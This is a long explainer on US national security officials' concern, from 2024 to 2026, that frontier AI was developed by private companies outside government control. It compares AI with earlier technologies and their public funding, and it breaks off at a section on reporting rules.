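# Biden officials' concern that transformative AI was being built outside government control

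## What Biden's security officials said about private control of AI

On 24 October 2024 the White House released the first US national security memorandum on artificial intelligence (AI). Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's National Security Adviser, presented it that morning at the National Defense University in Washington. He told an audience of military officers, diplomats and intelligence staff that private companies, not the government, were leading the development of AI, unlike that of nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. During 2025 Sullivan and his former colleague Ben Buchanan went further, eventually claiming that AI was the first technology of such military importance to be developed with little involvement from the US government.

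Sullivan held his post throughout Biden's term, from 2021 to 2025, and then became a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School. Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations, held several jobs in the Biden White House, including special adviser on AI. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy. By September 2025 Chhabra ran national security policy at Anthropic, one of the companies whose relations with the government were at issue, so he had an interest in the subject when he made his later remarks.

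In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalled that a small White House group, including him and Chhabra, arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would be central to AI. With Sullivan's backing, they spent 2021 and 2022 putting in place export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may send abroad, to keep the most advanced chips from China. The administration therefore had some control over where American chips went before it had comparable control over the models that American companies were training with them.

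### The memorandum and its terms

A national security memorandum is a written directive from the president to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It sets policy and assigns tasks, usually with deadlines. It cannot provide money that Congress has not appropriated, and it does not bind private companies. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, gave instructions to some two dozen officials, from the vice president to the director of the National Science Foundation.

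Biden had called for the memorandum a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, his main order on AI. The finished text was nearly 40 pages long, with a classified annex mainly about threats from adversaries. The memorandum's three objectives were for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI, for its security agencies to use powerful AI with safeguards, and for its diplomats to keep working toward international rules.

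Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired the memorandum. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* gives the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper whose drafters recommended a massive buildup of nuclear and conventional arms against the Soviet Union. CSIS's analysts thought the analogy imperfect because Biden was not proposing an arms buildup. The government of 1950 also owned the bombs that NSC-68 was about, a difference that bears more directly on Sullivan's complaint.

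The memorandum is mainly about frontier models, which Biden defined as general-purpose AI systems near the best performance of their day. Familiar examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and the companies that train such models are called frontier labs. CSIS noted that Biden mostly passed over the AI of the preceding decade, such as face and voice recognition, which already had significant military and intelligence uses. The officials' concern about private control therefore applied only to one recent branch of AI.

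A frontier model is stored as weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Biden used the broader term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make a model's capabilities much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use, and named weights as the leading example. Private ownership is a security question partly because a frontier lab's most valuable possession is a file, and the lab decides who can access it.

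President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It had been in force for just over nineteen months.

### Sullivan's speech of 24 October 2024

Sullivan said three features set AI apart from electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet. The first was speed, which he illustrated with protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape. By 2018 scientists had established the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of laboratory work. By 2022 Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions of proteins, almost all those known to science. Sullivan said a military or intelligence application that his listeners were working on that day could look fundamentally different in six weeks.

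The next feature was uncertainty about how far AI would advance. Sullivan had spent four years asking scientists, company heads, engineers and campaigners what to expect, and they disagreed. Some thought capabilities would keep growing exponentially and might bring one of the great technological shifts in history within the decade. Others thought progress had leveled off or soon would, so most of the gains would come from applying existing systems. Sullivan did not choose between these views. He described his job as having a policy that would work anywhere along the range. He relied on these conversations for his account and mentioned no government forecast to compare with the companies' own.

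The third feature was private leadership, which Sullivan said made the other difficulties worse. Many of the technological leaps of the past 80 years, he said, had come from public research, funding and procurement (government purchases from companies). The government had taken "an early and critical role" in nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet, but not in most of the recent AI revolution.

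He qualified this claim more than later retellings suggest. He said the Defense Department and other agencies had "funded a large share of AI work in the 20th century," and he applied his contrast only to the last decade or so. He also called private leadership "something to celebrate" in many ways. American companies, he said, had given the country a real security lead and were competing abroad with Chinese firms such as Huawei, and taxpayers did not have to cover the full cost of training the models, which could be "staggeringly high." He weighed these benefits against the government's duties to keep markets open, protect privacy and civil rights, and make sure nobody used AI to undercut national security. He thought the government was "fully capable of managing this healthy tension."

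For most of the speech, Sullivan worried that American agencies would be slow to use what American companies had made. The country might have the best team, he said, and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field." He therefore proposed that agencies find easier ways to work with AI companies and cloud providers, that counterintelligence officers warn developers about theft, and that the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, examine the most advanced systems before release. He also did not ask for the government to take over a lab or train a rival model.

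In October, Sullivan used "first-ever" to describe the strategy, a framework for managing AI risks in security agencies, a code of conduct agreed with the G7 countries and a United Nations resolution. He did not say then that AI was the first technology to come from private hands, a claim that came later.

### The memorandum's own wording

Biden made the same point more briefly in section 1 of the memorandum. He first recalled that the country's security institutions had "pioneered technologies such as radar, the Global Positioning System, and nuclear propulsion" and then used them on the battlefield. In section 1(d), he wrote that a "paradigm shift within the AI field" had occurred "mostly outside of Government." The new systems depended on enormous concentrations of specialized computing power and on deep scientific and engineering skill, and the private sector had much of both. His clearest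 example was large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

His main conclusion was a warning about organization. Using the new systems would take infrastructure, skills and working habits that in many cases differed from what earlier technologies, including earlier kinds of AI, had required. If the government did not move quickly and in partnership with industry, it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors." Together, the two passages outline the officials' case that the security agencies, which used to have new technology in-house, would now have to get it from outside.

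The words "within the AI field" matter here. Buchanan, who had worked on the text, told ChinaTalk that people in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies tend to answer that they have done AI for a long time and funded plenty of AI research in the 1980s. That is true, but he was asking how fast an agency could take a model that Google or Anthropic had just released, get it onto classified networks and redesign its work around it.

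The day before the memorandum's release, two senior officials briefed reporters anonymously. According to the White House transcript, one said that innovation in the current wave of frontier AI "has really been driven by the private sector," and that if agencies failed to adopt it, the country could face a strategic surprise from a rival such as China. A reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' voluntary safety promises binding, so that they would not depend on the whims of chief executives. The official replied that talks with Congress were continuing, and that the memorandum emphasized "making commitments ourselves as a government." The exchange shows the limits of what the White House was attempting, since it had identified private control as a difficulty and responded with instructions to its own staff.

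Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, described the problem more sharply that week than the officials had. Chilukuri (2024) wrote that companies were making the overwhelming share of decisions about investment, development and even governance, and that frontier labs were selling a product with large security implications mostly to other private companies and to foreign governments. "This isn't the Manhattan Project," Chilukuri wrote, because in that project a few government laboratories made the breakthroughs. The situation also differed from the ordinary defense industry, where a handful of firms build for the government as their ultimate client.

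### How the claim grew stronger

Three days before leaving office, in January 2025, Sullivan called two reporters with a warning for the incoming administration. Their column, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, is a common source for the idea that officials had grown alarmed at private control. Its most striking claim is that AI, unlike atomic weapons, space and the internet, was being developed outside the government and its system of security clearances, by private companies as powerful as nation-states. The reporters attributed this to Sullivan but put none of it in quotation marks. The paraphrase may be accurate, but Sullivan can't safely be quoted as comparing AI companies to nation-states.

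His own quoted words were milder, though they went further than the October speech, in which he had described a tension that the government could manage. In January he said there would have to be a "new model of relationship" because of "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor." He said this might mean guardrails, regulation and some government support, or "something more ambitious than that," and that some of the smartest people he knew were working on the answer.

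In March 2025, Buchanan told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that AI was essentially the first revolutionary technology that the Defense Department had not funded. He acknowledged that private firms had often invented earlier technologies, but said defense funding had let the government understand them and shape their development. He said the government did not have that understanding or influence by default with AI.

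Sullivan made a similar claim in August 2025, at the end of an interview on The Cognitive Revolution titled *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. When the host asked whether he wanted to add anything, Sullivan talked about jobs, and then said that AI was "the first technology I can think of" with such profound uses in national security "that the government really had very little to do with." He found this "uncomfortable for a guy who thinks about government policy," especially because predictions about AI varied so widely. The podcast's show notes repeat the line without the words "I can think of," which makes his claim sound more certain than it was.

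In late 2025, Buchanan said AI was a revolutionary technology that came almost exclusively from the private sector, "probably the first one since the railroad." With nuclear weapons and space, he said, companies might have done the work, but "the government's cutting the check."

These statements make different claims. In October 2024, Sullivan was describing roughly a decade of progress, and he credited the government with much of what came before. His podcast remark has no such limit and, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with his speech. Buchanan's statements are about money, which makes them easier to check, and in the later one he acknowledges the railroad as a precedent, whereas Sullivan could think of none. The setting probably explains some of the differences, since a National Security Adviser announcing a presidential memorandum reads from a prepared text and a professor finishing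 a podcast does not. The October wording is the safest guide to what the administration believed when it wrote its policy.

### The argument in steps

None of the officials set out the reasoning in full. The reconstruction below draws on their various remarks and fills some gaps they left.

1. Frontier AI will weigh heavily in national security, perhaps within a few years.
2. When the state paid for earlier technologies of that kind, its money brought it four things: knowledge of the technology, secrecy around it, early use of it, and a say in its direction.
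3. Private firms paid for most of the work on frontier AI, and they carried it out.
4. The state therefore did not receive those four things as a by-product of paying.
5. It still needs them, both to defend the country and to limit the harm that AI could do.
6. So it has to obtain them by other means.

Knowledge is the part with the most direct support, because Buchanan said the Defense Department used to gain it through its funding. An agency that funds a program reads the results and needs people who can judge them. Sullivan learned about AI from meetings with lab chiefs and skeptics, and from demonstrations, which he told The Cognitive Revolution impressed him more than any description. He admitted that he had used AI tools much less in office than he did afterwards. When the host remarked that the White House reportedly still had nothing like ChatGPT, Sullivan answered, "It's a disconnect.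 I acknowledge it." The memorandum's substitute for inside knowledge was voluntary pre-release testing of models by government evaluators.

The evidence on secrecy is weaker. The state decides who may know what in a classified weapons program, whereas a frontier lab chooses its own staff and decides what to keep secret. This seems to be what the Axios reporters meant by development outside security clearances. Yet neither Biden nor Sullivan publicly proposed to classify the labs' work. Biden treated the problem as one of theft and made it policy to protect the AI work of companies and universities from foreign intelligence services, with government help where necessary. That policy would keep model weights from China without giving the government any power over what a lab chose to publish.

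These officials worried most about which country would learn to use AI first. Buchanan compared AI to the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War but did not really know how to use. The Germans learned how, and advanced across Europe with it at the start of the next war. Buchanan was "deathly afraid" that American companies would likewise invent the technology and another country's forces would learn to fight with it. He did not think a lead in computing power would prevent this. He thought a lead would give a government time, but that a government that wasted the time would deserve no credit for having had it.

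Influence over the technology's direction is the hardest of the four to replace. The government can steer a contractor that depends on its orders, but Chilukuri argued that frontier labs do not depend on them. Sullivan seems to have acknowledged this with his phrase "new model of relationship," but he made no proposal. In a later essay for Foreign Affairs, Buchanan and his former White House colleague Tantum Collins proposed a "grand bargain" between the technology industry and the government.

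The weakest step is the claim that public money used to give the state all four things at once. Sullivan's own list of precedents includes personal computing and the internet. The government had an early role in both, but neither stayed secret, and it did not keep deciding what people built with them. Nuclear weapons and spy satellites fit the claim much better. When officials describe what the state lost with AI, they are comparing it with the most tightly held programs of the Cold War, and the loss looks smaller when compared with a more ordinary case. The state also had to pay for the research that gave it those four things, and Sullivan was glad that taxpayers had avoided most of the bill this time.

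The argument does not depend on AI being the first technology of its kind. Even if there were a clear precedent, the government would still lack inside knowledge of frontier models and a reliable way to steer the people who make them. A precedent might even be useful, since it would show how an earlier government had coped. Calling AI the "first" suggests that there is no earlier example to copy. The modest claim of October 2024, that most of the recent progress had happened outside government, is enough to support the conclusion.

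Some people in the technology industry worried instead that the government would take too much control. The investor Marc Andreessen, who was advising Trump's transition team, called his 2024 discussions with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying." Axios reported that he feared Biden would assert control by keeping AI in the hands of a few large companies and would suffocate start-ups. Sullivan remembered their conversation differently. He recalled Andreessen urging him to consider the advantages of a world that runs on American AI as well as the dangers, which Sullivan thought was a fair point. The administration's intent is unclear from these two accounts, but a government trying to regain influence over a private technology may find it easiest to deal with a few big firms, and smaller firms have reason to worry about that.

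Concern about dependence on private AI companies continued under Trump. The memorandum that replaced Biden's accused earlier administrations of having "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors," and directed agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system on which American forces relied. Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the change for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026 in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who had worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, found more continuity than change between the two documents. Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, described the government as a very large customer for something it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from." This is the strongest statement of the government's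 position by any of these officials, and it describes a present dependence that would exist no matter who had paid for AI research in 1985.

Chhabra objected to the idea that AI had come entirely from the private sector with no government involvement. "Sometimes we take the idea too far," he said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, a few weeks after Sullivan's podcast remark. He said many technologies that mattered to national security had begun in civilian hands, perhaps with some public research money, and the armed forces had adopted them after much back and forth. As an Anthropic executive, Chhabra had reasons to make private development of AI sound normal. But he had also coordinated technology policy in the White House that issued the memorandum, and anyone can check the historical claim he was disputing.

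## Whether AI was the first such technology built mainly by private firms

Chhabra was right. Private companies built the railroads and the electrical industry, mostly with private money, and private inventors produced the first practical radios and airplanes. All four changed how countries fought, so AI was not the first technology of such military importance to come from outside government. The claim that it was the first is much stronger if limited to the years since the Second World War.

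The word "built" causes some of the confusion. DuPont is a private company, and it built the reactors that made plutonium for the first atomic bombs, but nobody thinks of the bomb as a private technology. It helps to ask who paid to develop a technology, who its first large customer was, who could keep it secret, and who decided how people used it. Here are brief answers for ten cases:

| Technology | Who paid to develop it | First large customer | Who could keep it secret | Who decided its use |
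|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | US government | US government | US government, by law | US government |
| Space flight | US government, mostly | US government | Government, for spy satellites | Government, mostly |
| Internet | US government | Publicly funded researchers | Nobody, since its designers published | Federal agencies, then its users |
| Railroads | Private investors, with public help | Shippers and passengers | Nobody | The companies, except in wartime |
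| Electricity | Private companies | Factories, cities and homes | Nobody for long | Companies and customers |
| Radio | Private companies | Shipping lines and navies | Nobody for long | Companies, except in wartime |
| Airplanes | Private inventors | Armies | The inventors, briefly | Armies, then airlines too |
| Transistors and chips | Companies, then the military too | US military and NASA | The companies, in part | Companies and customers |
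| Public-key cryptography | Public research grants | Businesses, years later | Nobody after 1976 | Its users, within export rules |
| Frontier AI | Private investors and companies | Businesses and consumers | The frontier labs | The labs and their customers |

### Nuclear weapons, space and the internet

With nuclear weapons, the government had the control that Biden officials later found missing with AI. It paid for the whole Manhattan Project, about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Buchanan and Collins (2025) write in *The AI Grand Bargain* that the project would not have succeeded without DuPont, General Electric, Chrysler and other companies, all of which profited. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War, and this time it accepted only its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the government ownership of the country's fissile material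 and made information about bomb design secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist with no clearance.

Space flight comes close to being a technology that the government directed and paid for. Companies such as Grumman and North American Aviation built the Apollo spacecraft to NASA's orders and with NASA's money. Buchanan's favorite example, which he gave to ChinaTalk, was CORONA, the early spy satellites that dropped canisters of film from orbit. But there was a private exception even in 1962, when the telephone company AT&T paid for the communications satellite Telstar and reimbursed NASA for launching it. Congress responded that year by chartering a private company, Comsat, to handle the country's share of international satellite traffic, and let the president appoint three of its fifteen directors.

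The internet fits the officials' story less well. The Defense Department's research agency paid for the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, and a private contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built the first switching computers in 1969. The researchers published their designs. The National Science Foundation later ran the main American network and barred most commercial traffic from it, but the agency shut that network down in 1995 and had little say afterward over what people did online. Public funding gave the government knowledge of the technology and early use of it, but no secrecy and only temporary influence.

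Buchanan and Collins allow for such differences by writing that past breakthroughs came either directly from government efforts or "on the back of significant public funding." They include personal computing, which fits only the second, looser description because small companies designed the first popular personal computers for hobbyists. If drawing on earlier public research is enough to make a technology count as public, then AI also counts.

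### The railroads and the takeover of 1917

Buchanan named the railroad as the last precedent. Private investors put up most of the money for American railroads, though states and cities helped, and Congress gave the companies land and lent money to the builders of the first transcontinental line. That was more direct support than frontier labs received in their first decade. The railroads served ordinary shippers and passengers, and the government became a heavy user only in wartime. In January 1862, decades before the federal takeover of the railroads in 1917, Congress authorized President Abraham Lincoln to seize railroads and telegraph lines for the Civil War.

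When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroad companies tried to coordinate traffic between competing lines themselves, through a voluntary body called the Railroads' War Board, which five of their executives formed. The board could only make requests, and by winter loaded freight cars were jamming the yards around the eastern ports. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson ordered a federal takeover, using a power Congress had included in an Army spending act the year before. Two days later Treasury Secretary William McAdoo took charge as Director General of Railroads.

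Instead of buying the companies, the government paid them a guaranteed income based on their earlier earnings. It kept most of their staff and introduced standard designs for locomotives and freight cars. Some people campaigned to keep the system public after the war, but Congress returned it to its owners on 1 March 1920. Although the state had paid for only a small part of the railroads, it took full command of them within a few days because it already had a law in place. The existing managers could also keep running the trains under new orders. A frontier lab might be harder to take over this way, since researchers who disliked the new management could leave.

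### Electricity, which Buchanan left out

Electricity came after the railroad and is a better match for AI. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then political scientists at Oxford, studied it as a military technology in *Engines of Power* (2021). They treat it as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or the computer, meaning one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when people change other things around it. In the acknowledgments, they thank Buchanan for comments, four years before his remark about the railroad.

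Companies developed electric power in the 1870s and 1880s for lighting, factories and transport. Navies then used it for searchlights, gun control, signaling and submarines. By 1960, electrical equipment made up 30 percent of the cost of a British warship. Few people had foreseen this. Many commentators had expected electric death rays, but the most important uses were in communications.

The American naval officer and inventor Bradley Fiske complained, as a Pentagon official might today, that sailors who became skilled with electricity left the Navy for colleges and companies. According to Ding and Dafoe, militaries normally depend on civilian industry for a general-purpose technology, because civilians have so many more uses for it than soldiers do. They conclude that armed forces with a strong civilian industry to draw on gain the most. Russia, for example, was the first to jam an enemy's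 radio in battle, against Japan in 1904, but it could not keep up with Britain in electrifying its forces. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

On this account, private leadership in AI is an advantage to the American government, as Sullivan also said. One weakness of the comparison is that electrification took decades, which gave slow navies time to catch up, while Sullivan's first worry about AI was its speed. Ding and Dafoe expected AI's military effects to be slow too, but they made that forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT, and based it mainly on one detailed case.

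Their earlier work helps to explain why private origin matters at all. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a rough formula for how much attention a technology needs from the top of a government:

Strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or danger that falls on people other than those making the decisions, so companies and individual military services, left alone, will give it too little attention. Rivalry is the extent to which one country's gain from the technology is another's loss. Ding and Dafoe call this factor "nationalization," but they do not mean public ownership. They multiply the three factors, so a technology that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic in this sense.

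Oddly, nuclear weapons may score low despite their enormous importance, because governments already own them and deal with the consequences. Railroads from 1850 to 1890 and electricity from 1890 to 1920 score high because the companies that built them could not capture all the benefits to the country. By this reasoning, a powerful technology in private hands needs more state attention than one the state already runs, which is close to what the Biden officials were saying. The same reasoning makes AI one of a series of powerful technologies built by private companies.

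### Radio and the creation of RCA

Guglielmo Marconi founded a company in Britain in 1897 to sell wireless telegraphy, and shipping lines and navies were among its first big customers. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully. Ding and Dafoe attribute the delay to senior officers, who were used to full command of their ships and did not want orders from shore. Marconi's demand for a yearly royalty on each set added to the delay. The Navy refused and later bought German equipment. Radio was therefore an earlier case of a private supplier trying to set continuing conditions on the military's use of its technology.

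When the United States entered the war in April 1917, President Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the country's private radio stations. The Navy also protected manufacturers against patent suits so that they could combine inventions owned by rival companies. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted to make the Navy's control permanent, but Congress refused.

In 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell its powerful long-distance transmitters to the Marconi company. Two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, feared that Britain would dominate radio as it already dominated undersea cables, and they urged General Electric not to sell. General Electric instead bought out Marconi's American subsidiary and used it to found the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October. RCA's rules reserved at least 80 percent of its shares for Americans and allowed a government representative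 at board meetings, a role Bullard was the first to fill.

RCA may be the most useful precedent for Sullivan's "new model of relationship." The Navy did not own or fund RCA, yet it got an American supplier and a place at the company's meetings, though not much influence over what came next. Within a few years RCA was earning more from selling radios to households, a business neither Bullard nor Hooper had been trying to create, than from sending messages.

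### Airplanes and chips, where the military arrived as a buyer

Wilbur and Orville Wright paid for their own experiments. The War Department had given $50,000 to a rival, Samuel Langley, whose machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. The Army turned the brothers away in 1905 and signed its first contract with them in 1908.

After that, governments became the main buyers of airplanes. Although public money had not created the airplane, it soon determined which kinds companies built. Britain had 154 airplanes when World War I began in 1914 and was making 30,000 a year by its end, according to figures from the energy historian Vaclav Smil that Ding and Dafoe quote. The United States entered the war with fewer than 300 second-rate planes, and within three months Congress voted $640 million for aircraft engines. The government also pressed the manufacturers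 to share their patents.

Scientists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better parts for telephone equipment. They showed it to military officers shortly before announcing it in 1948, and the officers did not classify it. The historian Thomas Misa has described how the Army Signal Corps then did much to turn the laboratory device into a product. AT&T licensed the invention widely, partly to avoid trouble with antitrust officials.

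Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor independently invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, in 1958 and 1959. The first chips were too expensive for most civilian products. The Air Force wanted them for missiles and NASA for the Apollo guidance computer, and in 1962 the government bought essentially all that American companies produced. By 1968 it bought a little over a third. Chipmakers therefore needed the armed forces for years, and during that time the military could demand reliability and learn how the parts worked.

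Companies then found bigger customers than the government. Buchanan and Collins count the microprocessor among the results of teamwork between business and government, but Intel designed its first one for a Japanese desk calculator maker. The government was never the main buyer of frontier AI. Consumers and software companies were paying for it before the Pentagon had decided how to use it, so the Pentagon never had the leverage that the Air Force had over chipmakers in 1962.

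### Public-key cryptography, which the government paid for and could not contain

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way to do without this step by giving each person two linked keys, one public and one private. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised a practical version, known as RSA, which later protected much of the internet's traffic.

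The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was used to having cryptography almost to itself. Its officials told the National Science Foundation that only the NSA could fund research in the field, but they could cite no law that gave it this power. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting such research to foreigners might break the rules on arms exports. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, presented his work anyway. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests. By 1981 the NSA had settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

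The US government had also helped pay for the work it was trying to restrain. The inventors of RSA thanked the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research for their support. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out essentially the same method before they did, in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Neither government could stop the method from spreading. This complicates the officials' argument. The state got secrecy when the research took place in its own facilities or under contract, but usually not when it gave grants to universities.

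### How federal research money changed after the 1960s

The federal share of American research and development peaked in 1964 at about two-thirds, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which works for Congress. It has fallen a long way since. The National Science Foundation's statistics center, in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, estimates that in 2024 the federal government paid for $148 billion of a total of $792 billion, or about 19 percent. Businesses paid for $592 billion, about 75 percent. (These amounts are in 2017 dollars, to remove inflation.)

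Federal spending nearly doubled over those sixty years, from $78 billion in 1964, but business spending grew far faster. NCSES also found that federal spending fell as a share of national output, from a peak of 1.86 percent in 1964.

The change in who carried out federally funded research and development is more revealing. In 1964, companies carried out $45 billion of it, or 57 percent. In 2024 they carried out $28 billion, or 19 percent, and most of the rest went to universities and the government's own laboratories. Buchanan's picture of the government "cutting the check" for companies' work fits 1964 well, but that had stopped being the usual arrangement long before anyone trained a large language model.

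Universities and basic science still depend heavily on public money, though less than they did. The federal government paid for 70 percent of basic research in the 1960s and 40 percent in 2021, according to SSTI, an American organization that promotes regional innovation. These figures make AI look less like a sudden break. Most new American technology already came from companies that paid for their own development, though it was AI that alarmed the National Security Council.

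### Who makes the models

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 91.6 percent, according to Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities made one alone and five with companies, and other kinds of organization made two. OpenAI made 19 of the 95.

The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as a technical advance or heavy citation, so its count is incomplete. The count also gives small and huge models equal weight. Weighting models by computing power would probably give companies an even larger share, because they trained the largest models.

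Most of these companies now keep their methods to themselves. They released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of the data behind them. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. A government official could have learned a good deal about the best models from published work at that time, but by 2025 would have needed the companies' cooperation.

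### The 33-to-1 ratio

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations offers a striking comparison of private and public money. In the 2025 fiscal year, writes Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, Washington invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defense AI research and development, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Dividing one by the other gives

$109 billion ÷ $3.3 billion ≈ 33

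so companies and investors seem to have outspent the government by about 33 to 1. The arithmetic is right, but the two numbers measure different things.

The public and private figures cover different periods. The public figure is for the 2025 fiscal year, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. It is also the amount Biden requested from Congress, since the budget supplement from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, gives actual spending for 2023 but not for 2025. Agencies also have to judge what counts as AI spending, because NITRD's total includes the AI portions of other programs as well as programs that are mainly about AI.

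The $3.3 billion figure excludes defense, a serious omission in an argument about national security. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* puts core AI research for 2025 at $314 million for the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and $233 million for the rest of the department. Adding both lowers the ratio to about 28 to 1, but this still excludes classified programs, which nobody outside the government can count.

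The $109 billion in private investment is what investors put into AI companies, not what those companies spent on research. They could also spend it on sales staff, offices or data centers, and many of them train no models and sell products built on someone else's. But the figure also misses some research spending, because it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI from their own earnings.

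Other published totals differ greatly. Stanford HAI reports about $5.9 billion in federal grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI in 2024, including defense. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. It reports $7.2 billion in committed money and a potential value of $91.8 billion, 98.9 percent of it at the Defense Department.

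| Public figure | What it counts | Ratio of $109 billion to it |
|---|---|---|
| $3.3 billion | Non-defense AI research requested for fiscal 2025 | 33 to 1 |
| $5.9 billion | Federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements in 2024 | About 19 to 1 |
| $91.8 billion | Most that AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 could be worth | About 1.2 to 1 |

The last ratio is worse than the first because a contract's potential value is a ceiling that the government may never reach, and it can cover purchases over many years. Most of that value is also for buying and using AI rather than inventing it. The middle row is the fairest of the three because it covers the same year and includes unclassified defense work, though it leaves out research inside government laboratories.

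None of this changes the fact that private investment in AI exceeded federal spending. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, recommended raising non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year. Three years later federal spending was still far short of that, as the Washington think tank SCSP (2024) complained. Even if Congress had funded the full amount, private investment in 2024 would have been more than three times as large.

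### What public science contributed

AI draws heavily on government-funded research. In the 1950s the Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. From the 1960s DARPA funded AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation, the procedure neural networks still use to learn from their errors, and thanked the Office of Naval Research for its support. Buchanan and Collins acknowledge this history and add that AI still benefits from publicly supported research, but they claim that "scaling up" AI was essentially private.

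Public science made frontier models possible, but no government agency chose to build one or had to approve the budget. Ideas such as backpropagation were public for decades before anyone could build a useful chatbot. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2020 a team at OpenAI, including future founders of Anthropic, found that performance improves steadily with more computing power, and companies then spent billions of dollars acting on that finding.

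Public money also went to open research, some of it outside the United States. Canada's government supported Hinton's work in Toronto during years when few others were interested. Such grants produced knowledge that anyone could use, but they gave Washington no special access to the resulting products. This history of public funding shows that it is wrong to say government had very little to do with AI, but the officials still faced the same practical problem.

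### Which version of the claim survives

Sullivan's podcast remark that AI was the first such technology the government "really had very little to do with" is wrong if taken literally. Electricity was an earlier example, and the government had a good deal to do with AI's science. Buchanan's statement that the Defense Department had not funded AI is also wrong if taken literally, because the Office of Naval Research and DARPA funded AI research. His later version, "the first one since the railroad," leaves out electricity, radio and the Wright brothers' airplane.

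The figures on both models and money support Sullivan's prepared remarks of October 2024, which he limited to the last decade or so.

Of the most militarily important technologies since 1945, frontier AI is probably the first for which American companies both paid for the expensive stage of development and found their main customers outside government. The government paid for that stage of nuclear weapons, satellites and the internet, and it was the main customer for early chips. The claim is uncertain because military importance is a matter of judgment. Someone could object that small commercial drones, which a Chinese company developed largely for photographers, changed the war in Ukraine before language models changed any war.

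Corporate secrecy sets AI apart from the older cases more clearly than private money does. An army officer in 1900 could watch the trains run, and a navy that bought a wireless set could take it apart. A customer who pays to use a frontier model through the internet never receives the weights or learns how the lab trained it. No railroad or electrical company could have kept the government this ignorant of its most important product. The labs' secrecy is still far from complete, because some companies publish their weights and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

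## Reporting rules and pre-release tests of private models

Frontier labs keep their methods and weights private, so a government has to rely on the company that made an unreleased model to find out what it can do. In October 2023, Biden used a law from the Korean War to order companies to report on their largest training runs. His officials also persuaded two labs to let government scientists test models before release. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the voluntary tests, and the small office that ran them has since changed its name twice.

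### The order to report

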